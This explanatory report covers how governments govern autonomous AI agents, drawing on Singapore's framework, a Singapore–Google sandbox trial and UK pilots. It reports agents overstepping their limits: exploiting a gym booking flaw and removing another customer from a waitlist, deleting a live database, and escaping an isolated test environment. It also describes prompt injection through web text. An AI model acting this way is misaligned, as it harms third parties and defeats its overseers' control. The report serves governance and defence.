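# Governing autonomous AI agents: sandboxes, limits on autonomy and human accountability

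## What is an AI agent, and why does it raise new questions of governance?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. A chatbot can explain housing benefit to someone who asks about it, while an agent with the right access can look up the claimant's records, fill in the form and send it. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and governments have begun to try them in public services. Governing agents means deciding which tasks they are given, what they may access or change, when they must stop and wait for a person, and who is accountable for the results.

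There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), relies instead on common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a user's goal. Software agents existed before language models, and some still follow fixed rules. The governance debate concerns the newer kind, in which a language model chooses the next step.

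### The parts of an agent

In 2025, Singapore's agencies and Google tried an agent on social assistance applications. Suppose a welfare office deploys one to help people apply for rent support, and an applicant writes that she lost her job in March and can no longer pay her landlord.

The model processes her message and works out what to do next. The office's standing instructions set out the agent's role and limits, for example that it must ask for missing payslips and never promise a decision. Memory stores what she wrote last week about her two children. Planning is the model's ability to break her request into steps, such as checking whether she qualifies, collecting the payslips, and completing and submitting the form.

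Tools let the model affect things outside the conversation. A tool is a function the model can call to act on another system, for example to search the tax records, write to the case database or send a letter. Protocols are the common formats for these exchanges. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for instance, connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another. IMDA also counts two protective components, controls and logging, as parts of an agent. Controls restrict what the agent can reach, block unsafe behaviour or require a person's approval, and logging records what the agent did.

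Each part can fail. The model may misread the applicant's intent and plan an application for the wrong benefit. It may call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong figure. A badly chosen protocol server may contain code that copies her data to a stranger. A document she uploads may contain hidden text that makes the agent serve someone else's purpose, an attack known as prompt injection.

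IMDA regards most of these risks as familiar, since agents inherit the ordinary weaknesses of software and the known faults of language models. The consequences are less familiar. An agent that gets the income ceiling wrong may record the error in the applicant's case file before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot would only give her a wrong answer that she can check.

### What an agent may do, and how much it decides

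IMDA distinguishes two properties of AI agents that people often confuse. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it is permitted to take, and its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act.

The range of actions an agent can take, or its action-space, depends on its tools, data access and permissions. Some tools work only inside a closed computing space and cannot affect anything outside it. Others connect to the organisation's own databases, or to outside services, where a mistake can affect third parties. For each connection, it matters a good deal whether the agent can only read data or can also write it.

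An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. An agent told to use its own judgement has more choices than one that must follow a detailed procedure. A person may approve every action, approve only the critical ones, or just review the records afterwards. Most agents inside companies follow fixed rules for some steps and let the model choose the others.

IMDA illustrates the distinction with a software engineering agent. Applied to the rent-support agent, it looks like this:

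| | Small action-space | Large action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Little autonomy | Reads one form and drafts answers in a fixed order; a caseworker approves each answer | Can search tax records, edit the case file and send letters; a caseworker approves each step |
| Much autonomy | Chooses which documents to read and what to look for, but cannot change or send anything | Chooses its own steps, edits the file and submits the claim without approval |

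A deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to use) can restrict an agent's autonomy without restricting its powers, or the other way round. An agent with read-only access that acts without approval can still give bad advice, but it cannot corrupt a record. An agent with broad powers could do serious damage even if a caseworker approves each step, because its safety depends on how carefully the caseworker checks, even when busy. Its powers therefore need to be considered alongside its autonomy. A very autonomous agent that can do almost nothing may be safer than a closely supervised one with broad powers.

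Computer-use agents make the action-space much harder to define. An agent with predefined tools works through fixed channels chosen by its developers, so the office could list everything the agent is able to do. A computer-use agent has one main tool, a computer with a browser, and it scrolls, clicks and types as a person would. This makes it useful where no purpose-built connection exists, as with many government websites designed for human visitors. But because it can take any action a person could take at the same screen, the office can no longer list them all. If the agent works in a caseworker's logged-in account, its action-space is roughly whatever that account allows on every page the browser can open, including pages nobody had in mind. The deployer then has to limit the agent in other ways, such as through the account's permissions or a list of approved sites.

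### Five kinds of harm

IMDA names five harmful outcomes: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems.

The most obvious kind of failure is an erroneous action, such as booking the wrong date or writing faulty code. The harm depends on the action. A wrong date for a staff meeting wastes a few minutes, but for a hospital appointment it may harm the patient's health.

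Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, as when it skips an approval that company policy requires. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case in Australia in which a man asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to book him a place in a popular morning class. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude model, found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waitlist, which the man had not asked it to do. Few people would think to tell a human assistant not to do this, so much of the work of governing agents consists of writing down limits that an employer of people can leave unsaid.

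Language models are known to produce biased text, so IMDA infers that agents built on them may also make biased choices in hiring, procurement or awarding grants. The rent-support agent, for example, might demand extra documents more often from applicants with foreign names. No single case would look wrong, so the office would find the pattern only by comparing many cases.

Data breaches can result from an attack or from an agent's failure to treat information as sensitive. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent gave out the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge, though it may have been handling the sale itself well. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) and its Korean counterpart tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such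 as customer service. They found that agents could complete a task and still mishandle the data, a failure that an organisation would miss if it checked only whether the task was done correctly.

An AI agent can disrupt connected systems by deleting databases or overwhelming services with requests. Singapore Law Watch's opinion piece *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers* cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database.

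The five categories overlap. For example, the gym agent's removal of a customer was unauthorised and also interfered with someone else's system. The incidents are individual news stories, so they show that these things happen but cannot tell us how often, or how risky a typical deployment is. By early October 2026, no government agency in Singapore had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

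Data protection and cybersecurity rules already cover many of these outcomes, so agents may not need new governance. Singapore's government takes roughly that view. Tan reports that a senior minister of state told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them for systems with more autonomy. Agents do make it harder to connect a rule to a person. In a conventional program a developer wrote the step that went wrong, and in an office an employee took it, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Nobody at the gym, at OpenClaw or at Anthropic chose to remove that customer, and neither did the man who wanted the class. IMDA says more generally that accountability is harder to discharge when actions emerge from interactions instead of fixed logic, and when several organisations each supply a piece of the system.

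### How an error grows

Agents work in steps, and later steps usually treat earlier results as fact. IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure in a supply chain, which leads to later orders that are far too large or far too small.

The welfare office might split its work among four agents. The first reads the applicant's payslip and records her old monthly wage of $1,800 as a weekly one. The second converts that to $7,800 a month, compares it with the income ceiling and marks her ineligible. The third sends a refusal letter. The fourth, which keeps related benefits consistent, reads the new income figure and suspends her childcare subsidy. Only the first agent made a mistake, but the other three worked as designed and each made it harder to undo. A caseworker who tested any of those three alone would have found nothing wrong.

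Long chains of steps also create more chances for error. If every step has a 99% chance of being right, and the steps fail independently, a 20-step task comes out entirely right about 82% of the time. Real agents won't match this calculation exactly, because some catch and repair earlier mistakes, and some mistakes make others more likely. But it shows why an agent that looks very reliable at each step can be much less reliable over a whole application.

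Several agents working together can also fail when none of them has made an ordinary error. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks those refunds. Agents that share memory may pass personal data to a less secure agent in the group. According to IMDA, whether such systems create a different kind of risk is still being studied. Speed makes these problems worse, because a chain of agents can finish before a human supervisor notices the first step.

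### Three things called a sandbox

A natural response is to test agents in a safe environment first, usually called a "sandbox". The word has three meanings in public debate.

An isolated environment, which is what engineers mean by a "sandbox", is a closed computing space meant to prevent an agent from affecting outside systems. A trial sandbox is a time-limited project in which an organisation tests agents on chosen uses under safeguards. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets firms test a product under its supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules.

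IMDA uses the word "sandbox" both for tools that cannot affect any other system and for the Singapore–Google trial, in which the agent worked with real chatbots, some of them in a staging area. A trial sandbox therefore need not be isolated from other systems. It also does not imply any exemption from the law; *AI Agents* (2026), by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), presents the trial as a way to learn how agents behave in practice.

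Confusing the three creates a false sense of security. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their isolated testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. A regulator's supervision would not have closed that technical gap. Likewise, testing an agent in a perfectly sealed environment reveals little about whether welfare applicants understand what it is doing on their behalf.

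### Singapore's framework and the steps around it

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI tries to bring the answers together for organisations that build or buy agents. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced version 1.0 at Davos on 22 January 2026. It builds on a general AI framework from 2020, according to the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with feedback from more than 60 companies, new case studies and a new treatment of risks from multiple agents. The framework has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus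 Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. In a parliamentary reply on 6 May, MDDI (2026) also described the framework as guidance that the ministry would adjust as necessary.

The framework came between a trial and a platform, and it is tempting to see each stage as the product of the one before. Singapore Law Watch does claim that the trial's findings directly shaped the decision to build a registry of agents. The stages overlapped, however. Version 1.0 appeared four months before the trial's findings did, although IMDA had taken part in the trial and did not need to wait for the published report. The main dates are these:

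- August 2025: Google and three Singapore agencies launch the trial sandbox, by CSA's dating, and run it for about four months. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI*, covering announcements of 28 August, still described the partners as exploring a launch.
- 22 January 2026: Singapore publishes version 1.0 of the framework.
- 20 May 2026: CSA publishes the trial's findings, and IMDA publishes version 1.5 on the same day.
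- 2 June 2026: The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that some officers are testing a suite of agent tools with a registry of owners and activities, ahead of a wider roll-out planned for later in the year.
- 14 October 2026: IMDA launches a starter kit for testing agents and names the first five companies accredited as outside testers.

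## What have governments learned from sandbox trials of agents?

Google and three Singapore agencies tested AI agents on government work for about four months from August 2025. The agents handled repetitive tasks on websites and forms well, but they also put personal details into applications that did not require them and sometimes treated ordinary text on a web page as an instruction. It is much harder to establish how often they did these things and whether they were ready for the public.

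### How the Singapore trial worked

The government wanted to understand how agents go wrong before it relied on them. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo (2025) asked what permissions agents should have, when a person should be involved, and who should be accountable if things go wrong. She announced that Google would give her ministry's agencies early access to Project Mariner, a computer-use agent.

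The agencies were CSA, IMDA and GovTech, which builds the government's digital services. According to CSA, the partners chose three uses with different levels of risk: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and helping people apply for social assistance. A mistake in an application could leave a family unable to pay its rent, which is more serious than the few hours an engineer might lose to a mistake in a website check.

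**Website checks.** The testers planted faults for the agent to find, including dead pages, filler text and web addresses from a staging copy of the site. This is a sound design because the testers know the right answers in advance. CSA reports that the agent correctly identified the faults. The agent also measured page loading times and tested the search boxes. A conventional testing script can only check what an engineer has specified, whereas an agent can notice that filler text is out of place on a page.

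Before a government chatbot goes live, testers have to send it many awkward or harmful prompts and check its replies. In the trial, the agent did this through the chatbots' own web pages. It entered the prompts with close to full accuracy, even across languages and formats, according to Fintech News Singapore. Judging whether the replies were safe is harder, and the accuracy figure doesn't cover it. CSA says only that the approach was "not entirely error free".

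Early on, the agent's own safety filters stopped it from passing on prompts they classed as harmful, although the purpose of the exercise was to send such prompts. Filters that suit the general public can therefore make an agent useless as a tester, and somebody has to decide who may loosen them. CSA recommends that systems be safe by default and allow only limited customisation.

**Social assistance applications.** The agent guided a user through an application from start to finish. It detected missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details, and prompted the user about it. The partners also identified points where a person should step in, for instance when the agent lacked the information to complete a field.

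This use produced the most worrying errors. The testers gave the agent information that the application did not need, to see whether the agent would leave it out. In a significant number of cases the agent put some of it into the form, and only occasionally asked a person first. If the applicant for rent support had also uploaded a hospital letter, for example, the agent might copy her diagnosis into the form. Even if every answer on the form were true, many officials might then be able to read her diagnosis in the case file.

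Even without a planted attack, the agent also occasionally visited other, potentially malicious websites after mistaking text on the page for an instruction. The testers separately tried prompt injection in both the website checks and the assistance applications, in settings where an advertisement could plausibly carry hostile instructions. Such text could lead an agent to treat a harmful action as a necessary part of its task. CSA calls this the trial's most prominent security risk and warns that it could extend to running an attacker's code.

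### Working from screenshots

Some of these problems arise because the agent works from screenshots. It takes one, the model interprets it and chooses a click or keystroke, the browser carries out the action, and the agent takes another screenshot.

Screenshots are a poor way to read a crowded page. In a benefits table with forty rows of small figures, the model could misread a digit in any row, and the screenshot leaves out anything below the bottom of the screen until the agent scrolls. CSA suggests adding other techniques when a task demands higher accuracy, especially with information-dense content.

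Screenshots also collect too much. An agent that needs an applicant's address will also capture the bank balance and identity number displayed beside it. A purpose-built connection to a database could supply only the address. With a screenshot, someone must work out beforehand what the agent needs to see and hide the rest, which Fintech News Singapore describes as a technical challenge in its own right. Hiding too much is also a problem, because the surrounding details often help the agent interpret the page correctly.

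### The missing error rates

CSA's account of the trial gives no error rates. Fintech News Singapore, which covered the full report, also describes the results in words, such as "close to full accuracy" and "a significant number of cases". These descriptions show what can happen, but a welfare office couldn't use them to estimate how many mistakes to expect in its first thousand applications.

The number of tests matters as much as the score. If the testers planted ten faults and the agent found all ten, that would be encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because an agent that misses a quarter of all faults would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time. With 100 planted faults, a perfect score would be good evidence that the agent misses no more than about 3% of faults of that kind.

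False alarms matter too. If a site has 10,000 pages, 50 of them faulty, and the agent wrongly flags 1% of the sound pages, it will produce about 100 false alarms, twice the number of real faults. Engineers might soon stop reading its reports, even if it is good at finding dead pages.

For social assistance, the most useful figure would be the share of applications made with the agent that were complete, correct and free of unneeded data. It would be more useful still alongside the same figure for people who applied alone or with a social worker. CSA says the agent could reduce the need for helplines and in-person help, which may well be right but is a forecast until someone makes that comparison.

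### The UK's numbers for a chatbot

The UK has published fuller figures, though for a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. It answers questions using the guidance on the government's website and takes no action for the user. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 recruited users asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app.

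Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers and rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% figure describes only the questions it answered, about four in five questions within its scope got an accurate answer.

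Other figures deserve more caution. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the study analysed only 45 responses, so the 73% probably represents 33 people. The team also counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is a good result, but the count can include only attempts that somebody noticed.

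An accuracy of 90% may be good enough for a chatbot that links to its sources and tells people to double-check, but an agent that submits claims would get one in ten wrong at that rate. Some users in the pilots wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, which would be closer to an agent.

The same team has started testing agents. In *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, Kowalczyk describes an experiment in a test environment where the Chat agent could consult a map of government services, showing how they relate and when each applies. The agent is meant to choose the right services for a user and organise them into a list of tasks. This is a more cautious starting point than a browser, because the agent picks from services the government has already described.

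Anthropic is working with the UK's Government Digital Service on an assistant for jobseekers, and the government has spoken of using agents in national services as soon as 2027. Both announcements describe plans, so other governments can't learn from them whether the agents work.

### Agents do worse than chatbots in safety tests

An agent may not match the safety record of the chatbot it grew out of. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published results from a joint exercise in which several governments tested agents in different languages. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier joint exercise that tested conversations, pass rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the size of the gap means little, but UK AISI treats the lower pass rates for agents as a sign that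 they may be harder to make safe.

Agents can also leak data without being attacked. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on leaks from agents has looked at deliberate attacks. The study, which reports the Singapore–Korean test of 12 realistic tasks, instead used ordinary requests from well-meaning users. None of the three agents was both correct and safe throughout. The unneeded data in Singapore's assistance forms looks like the same weakness, so the problem is probably not specific to Google's agent.

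### How regulatory sandboxes work

In the Singapore and UK trials, governments tested systems for their own use. A regulatory sandbox mainly serves companies that want to launch a product and are unsure how the law applies to it.

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move it to 2 August 2027.

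A company that enters such a sandbox first agrees on a plan with the national authority. It then develops and tests its system for a limited time before release, in some cases under real-world conditions. The authority's staff advise on risks and on how to meet the Act's requirements, and can suspend the tests if the company cannot control a serious risk. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The company can use it as evidence in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk AI system must pass before it goes on sale.

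A sandbox gives the company only limited legal protection. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. A tenant who loses her home because of a faulty agent could still sue, even if the agent was in a sandbox at the time.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs two schemes for AI at different stages of development. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments, with technology from the chipmaker Nvidia. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system with real customers and want the regulator's help. Firms in either scheme remain responsible for following the FCA's rules. Neither scheme is specifically for agents, although a bank could test one in either.

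### Do regulatory sandboxes achieve anything?

The best evidence comes from earlier sandboxes for financial technology. The FCA opened one in 2016, and many other regulators later copied it. The FCA's sandbox let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and the FCA could give them individual guidance, restricted licences or, in some cases, waivers from its rules.

In a 2017 review of its first two rounds, the FCA reported that 146 firms had applied. It had accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. Around 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. The FCA had picked promising firms, though, so many of them might have launched anyway.

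Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, made a more careful comparison. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They attribute this to the sandbox easing two problems for investors, who know little about young firms and worry about what the regulator will do to them. Selection is a concern here too, because the regulator may spot good firms for the same reasons investors do, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

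Even if its findings are correct, the study shows only that the sandbox helped firms raise money. It did not measure whether customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules. Those outcomes would be more relevant to a government deciding whether to let agents handle benefit claims. Investors' confidence is also a doubtful guide to safety, because it comes partly from the regulator's apparent approval.

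### From a trial to a deployment

A successful trial shows that an agent can do a task under trial conditions. Public deployment changes several of those conditions at once, mostly for the worse.

An agent's tasks are the first thing to change after a trial. Singapore's partners chose three uses in which the agent tested something or helped someone to apply, but none in which it decided a claim or paid out money. Good results on form-filling are weak evidence of how well an agent would do either of those jobs, so an office that expands an agent's job after a trial is in effect starting a new trial.

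The users also differ between a trial and a live service. The Government Digital Service recruited people for its web pilot and reached app users through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps. People who volunteer to test software on their iPhones are probably more patient and more comfortable with technology than the average benefit claimant. In Singapore, neither CSA nor Fintech News Singapore reports how many real applicants used the agent, if any did. A tester can plant a surplus document, but is less likely to reproduce the confusion of someone who has just lost a job and is filling in the form in a second language.

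Attackers make the biggest difference, because they choose when and how often to try. Suppose a hidden instruction works on the agent once in every 1,000 attempts. A trial with 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing the weakness. An attacker who tries 1,000 times against the live service has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then study what worked. Planted attacks are worth running, but a trial in which none succeeds mainly rules out easy attacks. Tests also need firm limits, since in 2026 some agents left the isolated environments where their developers were testing them.

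The vendor, Google, supplied the agent and helped to run the trial. Under the plan that GovInsider described at the outset, it would also evaluate the agents and issue recommendations jointly with the three agencies. On the day the findings came out, Google and the Singapore government announced a National AI Partnership, and MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) presents the findings as part of that news. CSA's summary names Google's Agent2Agent protocol as an example of the open standards that agents will need. It also divides responsibility for security among the platform, the organisation and the end user, and Google, as a platform company, has a stake in that division.

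None of this shows that the findings are wrong. Several are unflattering to Google's product, and the vendor's engineers are often best placed to explain a failure. But a company that hopes to sell agents to a government has little reason to push for the trial to measure and publish an error rate, and an agency that has just signed a partnership may not push hard either. Outside testers would help. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox used them in its pilot, which paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation. A government can also publish the number of tests and failures itself, whoever runs the trial.

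A trial can justify only a somewhat larger trial. CSA recommends controlled testing followed by incremental deployment in the real world, and the Government Digital Service has followed a similar path with its chatbot. It moved from the web pilot to a few hundred app users, then decided to open the service to everyone with the app before testing it across the main website. By continuing to score answers, the team found that accuracy had risen from 76% to 90% and that some users were getting no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The team then made the chatbot ask those users what they meant.

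## Which tasks should be given to an agent first?

Most official advice is to start with tasks where a mistake does little harm and somebody can undo it. That excludes much of what governments most want from agents, such as help with benefit claims, so a lot depends on how an office decides whether a task is safe enough. Singapore's framework lists factors to consider, and GovTech has published a more mechanical procedure, which starts from what an agent can do.

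### Likelihood and impact

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be, which an organisation should weigh against the benefits. Reducing the likelihood and reducing the severity take different remedies. For an agent that writes letters, better testing makes mistakes less likely, while removing the agent's ability to send letters limits the damage however often it errs.

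Impact depends partly on how much error the job can tolerate. An agent that summarises internal meetings can get a detail wrong without much consequence, but one that makes payments can't. Sensitive data increases the impact, especially if the agent's memory keeps the data from one session to the next. So does access to outside systems, because the agent can leak data to them or overload them with requests. Write access and a wide range of tools add to the possible damage. Impact also depends on how easily staff can undo an action. They can easily move a meeting, but they can't recall an email to an outsider, and a contract's obligations continue after the mistake is discovered.

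How likely an agent is to go wrong depends partly on its autonomy, since an agent that follows a set procedure is more predictable than one that chooses every step. It also depends on the complexity of the task, meaning the number of steps and the analysis each one needs. IMDA contrasts a simple task, picking out the action points in a meeting transcript, with a more complex one, applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders. Access to outside systems also matters, because an agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter a prompt injection than one that reads only documents kept by trusted colleagues.

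Version 1.5 added two factors, both about likelihood. One is whether an outside company provides or runs the agent, in which case the deployer may know little about how it works or what happens to the data. The other is the complexity of the whole system, which can come from several agents handing work to one another or from a combination of factors, such as a hard task given to a very autonomous agent.

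### Three tasks compared

The table below applies these factors to three tasks. The ratings are illustrative and are not IMDA's, and "high" always means more risk. They are for a website checker that reads a government's own public pages and reports faults to an engineer, a scheduler that books internal staff meetings, and a social assistance agent that fills in and submits applications for rent support.

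| Factor | Website checker | Meeting scheduler | Social assistance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Low: a dead link stays up | Low: a few wasted minutes | High: a family may miss its rent |
| Sensitive data | Low: public pages only | Medium: calendars show who is meeting whom | High: income, family and health |
| Outside systems | Medium: links can lead off the site | Low: internal calendar only | High: uploaded documents and other agencies' systems |
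| Read or write access | Low: reads and reports | Medium: changes calendars | High: submits claims |
| Difficulty of undoing an action | Low: nothing to undo | Low: staff can rebook | High: a late correction may come after an eviction |
| Autonomy | Medium: chooses what to inspect | Low: follows booking rules | Medium: fixed form, but chooses what to ask and include |
| Task complexity | Low: each page is a separate check | Low: few steps | High: many linked steps |
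| Third-party agent | Medium: bought from a vendor | Medium: bought from a vendor | Medium: bought from a vendor |
| System complexity | Low: one agent | Low: one agent | High: several agents share the work |

The website checker should start first. Its main weakness is that it could visit other websites by mistake, as the agent in Singapore's trial sometimes did, but the office can block those. The scheduler could start too, if it works better than an ordinary calendar program. IMDA notes that software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent does, and finding a free half-hour may be one of them.

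The office should hold off on using the social assistance agent, at least in this form, because its errors would be fairly likely, serious and hard to undo. But the office can change the task instead of waiting for a better model. The agent could read a draft application and point out a missing payslip, with no power to send anything, and the applicant would submit the form. It would still see her income and family details, so the rating for sensitive data would stay high.

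Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because an agent that can delete the payments database is not low-risk, even with eight low ratings. The vendor row doesn't help distinguish between the three tasks, although it might help in choosing between two products for the same task.

### Why long tasks are riskier

If steps are independent and an agent never recovers from an error, one that is right 99% of the time at each step has about an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, but only about a 61% chance of completing 50. To complete 50 steps correctly 99% of the time, it would have to make no more than about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

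The chance of getting every step of a task right can be estimated as *p* to the power *t*, where *p* is the chance of getting a step right and *t* is the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula as a simple baseline and show how real models depart from it. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main comparison had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by the fifteenth turn.

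Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5, one of these models, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The 99% in the example is therefore not an estimate for current agents. However, the models were only adding numbers, which is much simpler than assessing a claim.

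Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found similar evidence in results on more realistic tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete by how long they would take a person. A constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results fairly well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, a benefits office that needs 99% reliability could give it only tasks that take a person less than a minute.

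Ord revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that an agent probably becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. That would make long tasks less daunting, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half 10%. Agents would complete about 47% of 20-step tasks and 34% of 40-step tasks, whereas a constant failure rate based on the 20-step result would predict only 22% at 40 steps. The agents would do better than predicted because most of the successes at 40 steps come from the easy half, even though the chance of failure per step stays the same throughout each task.

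### When correction helps

The 61% figure is too low if something catches mistakes before they do harm. If a check catches nine in ten mistakes and the agent then corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises to about 95%.

A model's review of its own work is a weak check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison it describes, the strongest of three models corrected only about 17% of its own errors, while a weaker one corrected about 27%. These were older models, but even if an agent corrected a fifth of its mistakes, its chance of completing the 50 steps would rise only from 61% to about 67%.

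Outside checks work better when a mistake produces something visibly wrong. A form can reject an identity number with a missing digit, and a program can fail its tests. Neither check would catch a weekly wage entered as a monthly one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents also tend to patch the latest symptom when they should recheck the original assumption, so their work can be consistent throughout and still wrong.

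The calculation is also too pessimistic for a task made of separate items. A website checker that inspects 10,000 pages takes many steps, but an error on one page doesn't affect the next. In a rent application, an error in the income figure carries into the eligibility check and then into the letter. An office choosing a first task should consider how many steps depend on earlier ones and whether anything tests the result along the way.

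### GovTech's method

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which is meant for a central team that has to assess many agents and can't study each one from scratch.

The team first lists the agent's capabilities, the actions it can take on its own, such as searching the internet, running code, making payments or sending official letters. Khoo and colleagues prefer this to a list of tools because several search products give an agent much the same capability, and a single connection to a code repository can give it many. The team also looks at the agent's components, such as its model and memory, and at the design of the system around it. The project's website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those specific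 to a capability.

The team must then identify a source, a type of failure and a resulting harm for each risk. For example, internet access (the source) could let an outsider manipulate the agent (the failure) and steal data (the harm). The team scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below the organisation's chosen thresholds. Each remaining risk has recommended controls. For hostile text on websites, these include filtering incoming text and using structured search services instead of copying whole pages.

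Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports. Of its 38 possible risks, 10 meet the thresholds, and those 10 lead to 17 controls. The second builds and runs simple web apps for people who can't program. Of its 48 possible risks, 25 meet the thresholds. More risks qualify partly because this agent has more capabilities and partly because its owner has set a lower threshold for likelihood. Organisations can therefore compare their risk counts only if they use the same thresholds.

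For the rent-support agent, the method would show which risks come with each ability. If the office removes the agent's ability to send official letters, it also removes the risk of false promises in those letters. If it also removes the ability to make payments, it no longer needs controls against unauthorised payments. The team could keep removing abilities until it was willing to try the remaining task.

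The thresholds are a weak point. In the research example, a risk has to score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If it must meet both, as the example suggests, then a catastrophic but rare failure, scored 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, is excluded. A government may need to plan for that kind of failure, so a sensible team would keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so there is no evidence that offices using it have fewer accidents.

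### Bounded, auditable and reversible work

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are stricter than IMDA. Their *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, to widen an agent's access in phases, and to withdraw access if the agent fails. Read literally, this would rule out the rent-support agent even as an adviser, since it needs to see the applicant's income.

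In GovInsider's *Is government ready for AI that acts, not just advises?*, Ensley Tan of the software company SAS recommends starting agents on work that is bounded, auditable and reversible, such as moving information between systems or reformatting documents. He says early agents should handle "process friction, not public authority", and he would be much more cautious with grants, benefits, licences and investigations. SAS wrote the article and sells this kind of software, but the advice is stricter than a vendor would need to give.

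"Auditable" covers whether anyone can check the work, which IMDA's factors do not directly address. Tan describes a government agency that had tried commercial chatbots and reasonably concluded that AI could help with audits. When it commissioned a prototype, it found that it also needed a record of the model's inputs, inferences and decisions, and a person to review that record. Dayos, a Singapore software company, similarly asks whether a person could realistically review the agent's work on each type of IT request.

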